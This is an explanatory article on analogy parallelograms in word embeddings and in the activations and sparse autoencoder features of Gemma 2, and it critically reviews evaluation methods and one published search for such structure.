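# Analogy parallelograms and other geometric structure in the sparse autoencoder features of transformers

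## Parallelograms, transformer activations and sparse autoencoders

An analogy parallelogram is an arrangement of four vectors, one for each word in an analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", in which the difference between the first two vectors equals the difference between the last two. Cognitive scientists proposed it in 1973 to explain how people complete analogies. Researchers now look for it inside transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, and especially among the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that reconstructs a transformer's internal state from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. If the parallelogram holds for a relation such as country to capital, the same vector leads from Austria to Vienna as from Switzerland to Bern, and adding it to another country's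 vector predicts the vector for that country's capital.

### From text to activations

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block, which gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ in one line:

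h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The activation of a token at layer ℓ is the vector h_ℓ. The model multiplies the vector from the last layer by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that recurs in the later experiments, has 26 layers, 2,304 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024, *Gemma 2*). It produces a separate vector for "king" at each layer in each sentence where the word occurs, and all of these vectors can depend on the words before it. Reporting a parallelogram among activations therefore requires choosing a layer and a context.

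### From an analogy to an equation

The 1973 proposal came from Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who placed animal words as points in a low-dimensional space and treated a relation as the difference between two points. To solve "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", they started at goat and added the difference between pig and rat. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, write the rule for words a, b, c and d as d ≈ b − a + c. Moving c to the other side gives the form that most later work tests:

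b − a ≈ d − c

Each side is an offset, the difference between the two members of a pair. Rearranging the equation gives c − a ≈ d − b, so a parallelogram represents two relations. With man, woman, king and queen, one pair of sides turns male into female and the other turns commoner into royal. This example became famous in 2013 with word embeddings, the fixed word vectors that came before transformers.

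A trapezoid is a looser structure than a parallelogram. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for four vectors in which b − a is proportional to d − c, so the offsets point the same way but may differ in length. Its example is Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. The only shared relation is country to capital, and the offset from Austria to Switzerland need not match the offset from Vienna to Bern.

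### Three measures

Write r₁ = b − a and r₂ = d − c. The cosine between offsets is

(r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

which is 1 when the offsets point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length, so it cannot tell a parallelogram from a trapezoid.

The Euclidean gap, ‖r₁ − r₂‖, is zero only if the two offsets have the same direction and length. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, note that this kind of distance is closer to the original parallelogram model, which required similar lengths as well as similar directions. But the gap depends on scale. Multiplying every vector by ten also multiplies the gap by ten, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how long the offsets are.

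Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of analogies for which the correct word is closer to the landing point b − a + c than any other word in the pool of candidates.

In a toy example with coordinates for person, female and royal, man = (1,0,0), woman = (1,1,0), king = (1,0,1) and queen = (1,1,1). The offsets woman − man and queen − king both equal (0,1,0), so the cosine between them is 1 and the gap is 0. The landing point, woman − man + king, is (1,1,1), which is exactly queen. Woman and king are each at distance 1 from this point, and man is at distance 1.41. Accuracy on this single analogy is therefore 100%.

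If queen moves to (1,2,1), the second offset becomes (0,2,0). The cosine between the offsets stays at 1, but the gap rises to 1, so the four points now form a trapezoid. The landing point has not moved, and queen, woman and king are all at distance 1 from it. Ranking the candidates by cosine instead of distance puts queen first, with 0.94 against 0.82 for the other two.

So nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on what else lies nearby, as well as on the offsets. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) makes this criticism of the whole method. Liu and colleagues also describe a second problem, which is that the landing point often lies closest to one of the three words in the question, and the expected answer ranks first only because experimenters exclude those three from the pool. In the toy example, that exclusion would leave queen as the only candidate, so any vectors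 would score 100%. Reports of accuracy should therefore state the size of the pool and the exclusion rule.

### Why a relation might be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason to expect parallelograms. It holds that a network represents properties of its input as directions and adds them up. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,

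h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

where ρⱼ(x) is the amount of property j in the input x and wⱼ is the direction for that property. Subtracting one word from another gives

h(b) − h(a) ≈ Σⱼ [ρⱼ(b) − ρⱼ(a)] wⱼ

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels every property the two words share. If woman differs from man only in being female, and queen differs from king only in the same way and by the same amount, each subtraction leaves a single term and the two offsets are equal, so the four words form a parallelogram. If the amounts differ, they form a trapezoid.

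Real pairs also differ in other ways. Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, while Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland. If the activations contain a direction for word length, each offset includes a different length term. Such a direction is called a distractor because it carries information irrelevant to the relation under study. Suppose one coordinate records being a capital and another counts letters. The offsets are then (1,−1) and (1,−7), which have a cosine of 0.8 and are 6 apart. Cuba to Havana gains two letters, so its offset is (1,2), and its cosine with the offset from Austria to Vienna is −0.32, although the capital coordinate is the same in all three offsets. Li and colleagues argue that distractors of this kind hide parallelograms in Gemma's activations, and they remove the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the known relation labels to choose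 which directions to keep. Whether a direction counts as a distractor depends on the question, so word length would not be one in a study of spelling.

The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it doesn't specify which features are directions, so its defenders can say that any counterexample falls outside it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset.

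Merullo and colleagues modelled the step from subject to object as a linear map, Wh + b, where h is the subject's vector. The map worked for relations whose pairs often occur together in the training text, such as country to capital, and failed for those whose pairs rarely do, such as company to chief executive. A parallelogram is a stricter special case, in which W leaves h unchanged and the map only adds the shared offset b.

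### Superposition

A space with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents many more properties than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this once features become sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. With five features and two dimensions, for instance, the feature directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, where reading one feature also picks up others that overlap with it.

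Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features stored in one number as h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel, leaving h at zero. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both are present on 0.25% of them, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) connects superposition to the previous hypothesis by noting that a model that linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions has to use superposition. Reading an activation one coordinate at a time then won't reveal the concepts, so finding their directions takes another tool.

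### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation x and processes it in two steps. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets most of the results to zero:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The output f is the code, a list with one strength for each SAE feature. The decoder then adds up one fixed vector per feature, each scaled by its strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

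Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, and the dictionary size M is the number of features. "SAE feature" here always means the learned unit. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) instead calls these units latents and keeps "feature" for the true but unknown properties of the data.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce a loss. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use

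loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features with non-zero strength, and λ sets the penalty for each. Their σ zeroes any strength below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes other designs, which keep only the K largest strengths or penalise the sum of the strengths instead of the count.

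The loss has no term for analogies and can work against them, as the four toy words show. A dictionary with three features, for person, female and royal, reconstructs all four vectors perfectly. It uses one active feature for man, two each for woman and king, and three for queen, an average of two. A dictionary with one feature per word also reconstructs the vectors perfectly, but it uses only one active feature at a time, so its penalty is half as large. When there is room for a fourth feature, the loss therefore favours whole words over the properties they share. In practice room is limited, since Gemma's vocabulary is about sixteen times the size of the smaller dictionaries that researchers train on the model.

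Those dictionaries come mostly from Gemma Scope, the public collection that Lieberum and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has SAEs for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Dictionary sizes run from 16,384 to about a million, and training fixes every decoder vector at length 1. One of the SAEs that Li and colleagues study, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, has about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on an average token. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes its SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

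### Three places to look

With an SAE attached to a model, a parallelogram could lie between four activations, between four decoder vectors or between four codes. Li and colleagues call the first kind model crystals and the second SAE crystals. The toy dictionaries show how easily the three come apart:

| Vectors compared | Cosine between offsets | Euclidean gap | Word nearest the landing point |
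|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1 | 0 | queen |
| Codes, one feature per property | 1 | 0 | queen |
| Codes, one feature per word | 0 | 2.83 | woman and king, tied |
| Decoder vectors, one feature per word | 0.96 | 0.25 | queen |

With one feature per word, the codes share no active features and don't form a parallelogram. The decoder vectors nearly form one, but it is slightly distorted because the length-1 rule shrinks woman, king and queen by different factors. With one feature per property, the codes form an exact parallelogram, but there is no decoder vector for queen, so a search for four matching decoder vectors would find none even though the model's activations form an exact parallelogram.

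Because the decoder is linear, a parallelogram among codes always produces one among the reconstructions x̂. The converse does not always hold, as the third row shows. Reconstructions are also imperfect substitutes for activations because, as Peng and colleagues point out, they contain less information about the token.

Decoder vectors also need caution because they depend on the SAE's training as well as on the model. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Shi and colleagues also quote a classical bound on how far apart vectors can be kept. Among any 16,384 vectors of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least about 0.02 in absolute value. This is very little overlap, so lack of room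 would not explain a parallelogram.

Finding the pattern in any of the three locations does not show that the model relies on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation, which means that someone can read a feature from the activations, and its use, which means that later layers depend on the feature to produce the output. All three measures concern formation. Testing use requires an intervention, such as adding woman − man to the activation for king partway through the computation and checking whether the model's next words shift towards queen.

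## King, man, woman and queen in word embeddings

Word embeddings are the simplest place to test for parallelograms because each word has one fixed vector, so there is no need to choose a layer or sentence. In 2013 researchers at Google introduced word2vec, a family of methods that learn such vectors from raw text, and used analogies to measure the vectors' quality. The best-known method, skip-gram, goes through a text one word at a time and adjusts each word's vector to predict nearby words.

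### The 2013 experiments

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the test now known as the Google set, which much later work reused. They listed word pairs by hand for five semantic relations, such as country to currency, and nine grammatical ones, such as adjective to superlative. They then joined pairs into questions, so that a list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500 questions. The whole set has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions.

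"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" tested word vectors on analogy questions, taking the word with the closest vector by cosine similarity as the answer. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word, so synonyms were errors. The search excluded the three words in the question, as the paper mentions in a parenthesis.

Their best skip-gram vectors had 1,000 dimensions and were trained on six billion words of Google News. They answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.6% for the best of the older public vectors in the comparison. Random guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would score close to zero. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, added about ten percentage points, which suggests that a single offset contains much information about its two words as well as the relation between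 them.

Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word vector. Their 300-dimensional vectors scored between 47% and 61% on the Google set, again with the question's words excluded as answers. They also found that plain addition combines meanings, so that Russia + river is close to Volga River. They explained this by relating a word's vector to the logarithm of the probabilities of the words around it. Adding two vectors then corresponds to multiplying two sets of probabilities, which favours words that fit both contexts.

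### Leaving the question's words out of the answers

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Tal Linzen ran the search with every word in the vocabulary as a candidate. For an analogy "a is to b as c is to d", such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", the word nearest to b − a + c was c (king) in 93% of cases and b (woman) in 5%.

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) tested the public Google News vectors without the exclusion rule, which prevents the input words from being returned as answers. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 74% to 21%. With a variant that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them, it fell from 75% to 47%. The rule also helped produce a famous example of bias. The vectors complete "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" under the standard code, which cannot return "doctor",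 but they give "doctor" when the rule is removed.

The Google set is also fairly easy. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, and again found that c was the most common answer when they allowed it. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, broke down the accuracies on BATS by type of relation:

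| Test | Vectors | Question's words excluded | Question's words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google set, all relations | word2vec | 74% | 21% |
| BATS, inflection (student, students) | word2vec | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| BATS, inflection | GloVe | 64.5% | 22.4% |
| BATS, derivation (home, homeless) | word2vec | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| BATS, world knowledge (Athens, Greece) | word2vec | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| BATS, word meaning (sofa, couch) | word2vec | 6.3% | 0.6% |

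GloVe is another method for learning word vectors from text. The score in the world knowledge row doesn't fall, probably because the correct answer to some of its questions is a word already in the question. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to white", for which the exclusion rule always produces a wrong answer.

Why does c win so often? Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write r₁ = b − a and r₂ = d − c as before. The landing point is c + r₁. Fournier and colleagues work out when it has a higher cosine with d than with c, and for vectors of length 1 the condition is

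r₁ · r₂ > 1 − cos(c, d)

The squared length of r₂ is 2(1 − cos(c, d)), so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that the cosine between them exceeds 0.5. The average cosine between word2vec offsets for the same relation is 0.295 for inflection, 0.198 for world knowledge and 0.031 for word meaning. The offsets tend to point the same way, but not closely enough to bring the landing point nearer to queen than to king.

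Rogers and colleagues proposed instead that the offset is too short to move the landing point far from c. Fournier and colleagues' measurements count against this. Offsets are about as long as the word vectors, and most of the movement is in directions where there are no words.

Once c is excluded from the candidates, the correct answer is often chosen just because it is c's nearest neighbour. Linzen tested this with a baseline that ignores a and b and returns the word closest to c. It got 70% of the plural questions right, since "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the offset. Subtracting the offset from c instead of adding it still scored 45% on plurals. Across all relations, the usual method scored 60% and the nearest-neighbour baseline about 24%, so the offset does contribute, but less than the 60% suggests. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, still lists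 both problems.

One defence of the exclusion rule is that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the words in the question. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to solve analogies, but a weaker one for studying the geometry, because the rule partly determines which word is returned.

### Do the right pairs matter?

Low accuracy when the input words aren't excluded doesn't show that the relation is missing from the vectors, because a cosine of 0.3 between offsets is far from chance in hundreds of dimensions. But offsets can also be similar if all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another. Every line from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, including the line from France to Beijing, so the vectors separate countries from capitals without recording which capital belongs to which country.

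Fournier and colleagues shuffled the second words within each relation to test how much of the agreement between word2vec offsets came from the two classes of words rather than the specific pairs. For world knowledge, the average cosine between offsets was 0.198 with the true pairs and 0.170 with the shuffled ones, so most of the agreement came from the classes. For inflection, shuffling lowered the average from 0.295 to 0.111.

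They turned the comparison into a pairing consistency score, which measures how well the cosines of true pairs separate from those of shuffled pairs. It is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate perfectly. Word2vec scored 0.851 on inflection, 0.679 on derivation, 0.559 on world knowledge and 0.539 on word meaning. Embeddings can rank in the opposite order on this score than on accuracy. On inflection, Numberbatch vectors, which draw on a knowledge base as well as text, had an accuracy of only 36% with the usual exclusions but a pairing consistency of 0.924.

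The 2013 finding holds in a weaker form. Word vectors encode some relations as shared offsets, but they do this well for grammatical relations and barely better than chance for many semantic ones. There is little evidence of true pairing in the group of relations that includes country to capital, the standard example.

### Four facts to explain

Word2vec never sees an analogy during training, so the shared offsets need an explanation. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, look for one in how often words occur near each other. Let P(i) be the probability of word i and P(i,j) the probability that words i and j occur together within a few words. The co-occurrence ratio is

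M(i,j) = P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))

It is 1 if the two words meet as often as chance would predict, and higher if they attract each other. Word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products match the logarithm of this ratio. Korchinski and colleagues set out four earlier observations that a theory should account for:

1. The top eigenvectors of M, which are the main patterns of variation in the table of ratios, already separate words by aspects of their meaning.
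2. Analogies become more accurate as the word vectors include more of these eigenvectors, and then level off.
3. Vectors built from log M solve analogies better than vectors built from M.
4. An analogy survives when the training text contains no passages in which its word pairs occur together.

The evidence for the last point comes from *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020). For each semantic relation, they deleted every sentence containing one of its pairs from a corpus of about three billion words, and trained new word vectors on the rest. In the strictest version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, so Lisbon could not appear in a sentence with Portugal, Spain or Madrid. They also added other sentences in which the words appeared separately, to keep each word about as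 frequent as before.

Average accuracy on the semantic part of the Google set fell from 51.9% to 42.7% in this version. Accuracy on family relations such as king and queen fell from 91.1% to 72.9%, and on nationality adjectives from 86.4% to 83.1%. On the larger list of world capitals, it fell by about a third, from 49.4% to 33.6%. Some errors were near misses. With simple deletion, "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to" gave Barcelona and Valencia first, with Madrid fifth. Chiang and colleagues used the standard exclusion rule, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from closeness between words rather than from the offset. Still, king and queen clearly don't need to appear together in the training text for their vectors to end up in related positions.

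### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues describe each word by a list of attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Their main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others, so the ratio M is a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest version, an attribute's factor is 1 + s when two words share its value and 1 − s when they don't, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

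With two attributes, let r be +1 for royal words and g be +1 for female words. Then

M(i,j) = (1 + s₁ rᵢrⱼ)(1 + s₂ gᵢgⱼ)

Take s₁ = 0.6 for royalty and s₂ = 0.5 for gender. King and queen share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| woman | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
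| queen | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Subtracting the row for man from the row for woman gives (−1.6, 1.6, −0.4, 0.4), while queen minus king gives (−0.4, 0.4, −1.6, 1.6). These differ. Division works better, because in both cases the ratio between the rows is 1/3 in the columns for man and king and 3 in the columns for woman and queen. Changing a word from male to female multiplies its co-occurrence with any given word by the same factor, whether or not the word is royal. Logarithms turn equal factors into equal differences:

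log M(i,j) = log(1 + s₁ rᵢrⱼ) + log(1 + s₂ gᵢgⱼ)

To get from here to word vectors, note that rᵢrⱼ can only be +1 or −1. Any function of it is therefore a constant plus a multiple of rᵢrⱼ, and the same goes for gᵢgⱼ. This gives

log M(i,j) = constant + γ₁ rᵢrⱼ + γ₂ gᵢgⱼ

where γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)) for each attribute. The constant is the same for all pairs of words and cancels from every offset. The rest is exactly the dot product of vectors of the form

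Wᵢ = (√γ₁ rᵢ, √γ₂ gᵢ)

Woman − man and queen − king both now equal (0, 2√γ₂), so the four words form an exact parallelogram. With the strengths above, each offset is about (0, 1.48).

The same algebra explains why log M works better than M. Multiplying out the original product leaves an extra term, s₁s₂ rᵢrⱼgᵢgⱼ, which acts like a third attribute equal to r times g. This attribute decreases from man to woman but increases from king to queen, so it makes the two offsets less parallel. If the vectors built from M include it, the cosine between the offsets drops to 0.25 in this example.

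The model also accounts for the other observations. The top eigenvectors separate words by meaning because, in the model, each tracks one attribute, with the strongest attributes first. Accuracy rises with the number of eigenvectors because vectors that include royalty but not gender put king and queen at the same point, and it levels off once every attribute is included. A model with eight attributes has 256 words and 65,536 entries in its co-occurrence table. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of those entries, or 0.4%. King's position depends on its co-occurrence with all the other words, and the deletion leaves most of those entries unchanged.

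Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on a co-occurrence table from Wikipedia and found little loss of accuracy. They also checked that the model doesn't need a word for every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they removed 85% of the words and added noise to the rest, and analogies remained highly accurate.

The independence assumption is the model's weak point. If royal women appeared in contexts that neither royalty nor gender predicts, log M would keep an interaction term and the offsets would diverge. The basic model also gives a cosine of exactly 1 between the offsets, while the averages in real word2vec vectors are 0.3 or less. It explains the shared component of the offsets but little of the remainder, which may come from noise or from distractors such as word length.

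### Hierarchies

Many concepts also form hierarchies. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the approach to these hierarchies using WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations. They found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and that the effect shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of links between them.

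From this pattern they derived how the vectors for a regular tree of concepts should be arranged. The direction along which the vectors vary most mainly reflects how general a word is. The next direction separates the two largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones make finer splits, such as birds from fish and flowers from trees. They then sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the main directions in real vectors with the predicted ones. The vectors from both word2vec and Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, matched the prediction much better than when they shuffled the words.

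The Gemma result is for the unembedding vectors, which are the rows of the matrix used to score the next token. Each token has one such vector, so this part of a transformer resembles a word embedding. The result doesn't automatically extend to activations in the middle layers.

Nava and Wyart also revisited a finding by Park and colleagues, who argued that the step from a general concept to a more specific one should be perpendicular to the general concept's own vector. Moving from bird to fish should then change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Park and colleagues justified this by what a model needs to do with its concepts. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone, with no language model involved. These right angles are therefore poor evidence for a special mechanism that handles hierarchies.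 Nava and Wyart also conclude that function does not drive the organisation. That is harder to support, because co-occurrence may be enough to produce the pattern without being what produced it in Gemma. They acknowledge that a theory of how transformers learn such vectors is still missing.

### Relations outside the theory

In the attribute model, a relation changes the same attribute in every pair. Many relations don't fit this description. Up and down differ in one attribute and clean and dirty in another, so the model gives no reason for opposites to share an offset. Exact synonyms would not differ at all. This fits the low scores for word meaning in the table of accuracies. Chiang and colleagues' unmodified vectors also scored low on part to whole (2.9%), animal to sound (3.8%) and animal to shelter (3.3%), where it is hard to name one attribute that changes the same way in every pair.

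Relations that map several words to one are a problem for any theory of equal offsets. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois, and Illinois − Chicago can equal Illinois − Springfield only if the two cities have the same vector. Linzen found that accuracy on cities and states fell from 69% to 17% when the analogies were reversed to go from state to city, and suggested that the likely reason was that a state has many cities. That can't be the only reason reversal lowers accuracy, because accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has one capital.

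Attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year or a city's latitude, produce curves instead of parallelograms, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026).

The two theories also don't describe how a transformer uses the rest of a sentence to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Korchinski and colleagues give the example of "bank", whose co-occurrence counts combine its financial and river senses. Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their tests.

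## Searching Gemma's SAE features for parallelograms and opposites

An SAE's decoder vectors, like word embeddings, are the same in every sentence, so they can be searched for parallelograms without choosing a context. Li and colleagues ran such a search on Gemma 2 2B and found mostly noise, although their abstract reads as if the search had succeeded.

### Clustering the differences

If many pairs of features share a relation, their offsets should be nearly equal and form a cluster, which can be found without a list of word pairs. Li and colleagues computed the differences between pairs of decoder vectors and grouped them with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with K provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each cluster should correspond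 to one relation, so a cluster containing both Vienna − Austria and Bern − Switzerland would represent country to capital.

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 pairs, or about 134 million, and each pair gives a difference with 2,304 coordinates. Storing all the differences at four bytes per coordinate would take about 1.2 terabytes, and comparing every difference with every other would take about nine quadrillion comparisons. K-means avoids these pairwise comparisons by comparing each difference only with the K centres.

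Whether the clusters contain parallelograms or trapezoids depends on a choice made before clustering. K-means groups vectors by Euclidean distance, and for two offsets r₁ and r₂

‖r₁ − r₂‖² = ‖r₁‖² + ‖r₂‖² − 2 r₁ · r₂

This is small only if the differences agree in both direction and length, so clusters of raw differences yield parallelograms. Normalising divides each difference by its length. Both lengths are then 1, and the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2 cos(r₁, r₂), which depends only on direction. For example, the differences (0,1,0) and (0,2,0) are 1 apart before normalising and 0 apart afterwards. Clusters of normalised differences therefore yield trapezoids, some of which may also be parallelograms.

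The choice should matter less for decoder vectors than for activations. Every decoder vector has length 1, so the difference between two of them has length √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine between them. Most pairs of features are nearly perpendicular, so most differences are about 1.41 long. Even for a pair with a cosine of 0.3, the difference is 1.18 long.

The initial search "found mostly noise". Li and colleagues then looked at layers 0 and 1, where many features stand for single words, and then at the model's activations for known word pairs. The activations didn't form clean parallelograms or trapezoids either, which they attributed to distractor directions such as word length. The parallelograms they later showed, after removing those directions with LDA, are formed by activations rather than SAE features.

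They describe layer 0 as the token embedding, but Lieberum and colleagues explain that layer 0 in Gemma Scope is the first transformer block after the embedding. Even the earliest of these SAEs therefore works on vectors that an attention block has already changed using the preceding words.

### Why such a search returns noise

K-means always returns K clusters, even from random data, so finding clusters is not evidence of relations. It is also likely to group differences that share a feature rather than a relation. If a, b and c are perpendicular unit decoder vectors with no relation between them, the differences b − a and c − a both contain −a, so their dot product is 1. Each difference has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. Any two differences that start from the same feature are therefore about this similar, whereas word2vec offsets for the same relation had an average cosine of 0.3 at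 best.

Each feature also takes part in 16,383 differences, while the country-to-capital relation has only about 200 true pairs. An algorithm looking for large, tight groups will tend to find differences that share a feature before it finds any relation. This is a plausible source of the noise, but Li and colleagues did not measure it. A search could avoid the problem by comparing two differences only when they involve four distinct features.

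With that restriction, the number of comparisons would be less of a problem than it sounds. The cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. The highest of nine quadrillion such cosines would be around 0.17, so a relation with a cosine of 0.3 would stand out. Real features are not placed at random, however, so the right threshold would be higher.

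A clean cluster of differences could still be misleading, because decoder vectors, like word embeddings, may separate countries from capitals as groups without pairing each country with its own capital. With 200 countries and 200 capitals, such a cluster would contain 40,000 differences, of which only 200 would be between a country and its own capital. The search would therefore also need shuffled pairs as a control.

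### What the two versions of the paper claim

The 2024 preprint's search for parallelograms among SAE features gave mostly noise, and the improvement it reports from removing distractor directions is in activations. A reader of the abstract would reasonably conclude that the parallelograms are among SAE features, because the abstract introduces the vectors that SAEs produce, says that their small-scale structure "contains 'crystals' whose faces are parallelograms or trapezoids", and adds that removing distractor directions greatly improves these parallelograms.

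The journal version, from 2025, is more careful in three places and less careful in a fourth:

| Passage | 2024 preprint | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors as the cause of the noise | "We found the reason to be" | "We believe the reason to be" |
| Opening of the conclusion | "we have found" structure at three levels | "We have searched for structure" at three levels |
| Parallelograms after removing distractors | "get revealed" | "may be revealed" |
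| Where the related-work section places parallelograms | "in language models" | "in sparse autoencoder representations" |

The distractor explanation is untested. Distractors may well hide parallelograms in the activations, but that doesn't mean they hide any among the decoder vectors. An SAE might give word length its own features and leave it out of the others, in which case the search failed for a different reason. Testing the explanation would mean removing the distractors from the decoder vectors and searching again. This is harder than removing them from activations, because LDA requires pairs labeled by relation, and SAE features don't come with such labels. Layers 0 and 1 would be the natural place to try, since many features there can be matched to single words.

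The null result comes from a single search method that could miss real clusters, so it doesn't rule them out.

### Does fixing the length of decoder vectors matter?

The length of an activation vector can carry information. Every decoder vector has length 1, so the SAE must encode that information in the strengths of its features instead. A search that uses only the decoder vectors could therefore miss parallelograms that are present in the activations.

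The toy dictionary with one feature per word shows how much damage to expect. Its decoder vectors are

- man = (1, 0, 0)
- woman = (0.71, 0.71, 0)
- king = (0.71, 0, 0.71)
- queen = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58)

The offset from man to woman is now (−0.29, 0.71, 0), and the one from king to queen is (−0.13, 0.58, −0.13). Their cosine is 0.96, as given earlier. The cosine falls as the words share less. It is 0.82 if female and royal are each three times as strong as person, and it nears 0.65 as the shared part approaches zero. Even 0.65 is more than twice the average for the best group of relations in word2vec.

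The SAE's bias can further reduce the distortion from rescaling. The decoder adds the bias to every reconstruction, so a whole-word feature's vector points to the word from the bias rather than from zero. If the bias lies at the centre of the four words, at (1, 0.5, 0.5), all four are equally far from it. Rescaling then multiplies their feature vectors by the same factor, and the cosine stays at 1.

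Fixing the length of the decoder vectors limits which shapes they can form. Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere, and a flat slice through a sphere is a circle. The only parallelograms with all four corners on a circle are rectangles, so the two relations in an exact parallelogram of decoder vectors have to be perpendicular. Gender and royalty are perpendicular in the toy example, but relations that are not perpendicular in the activations could not form one. A trapezoid has to be symmetrical, so Austria and Switzerland would need to be exactly as far apart as Vienna and Bern.

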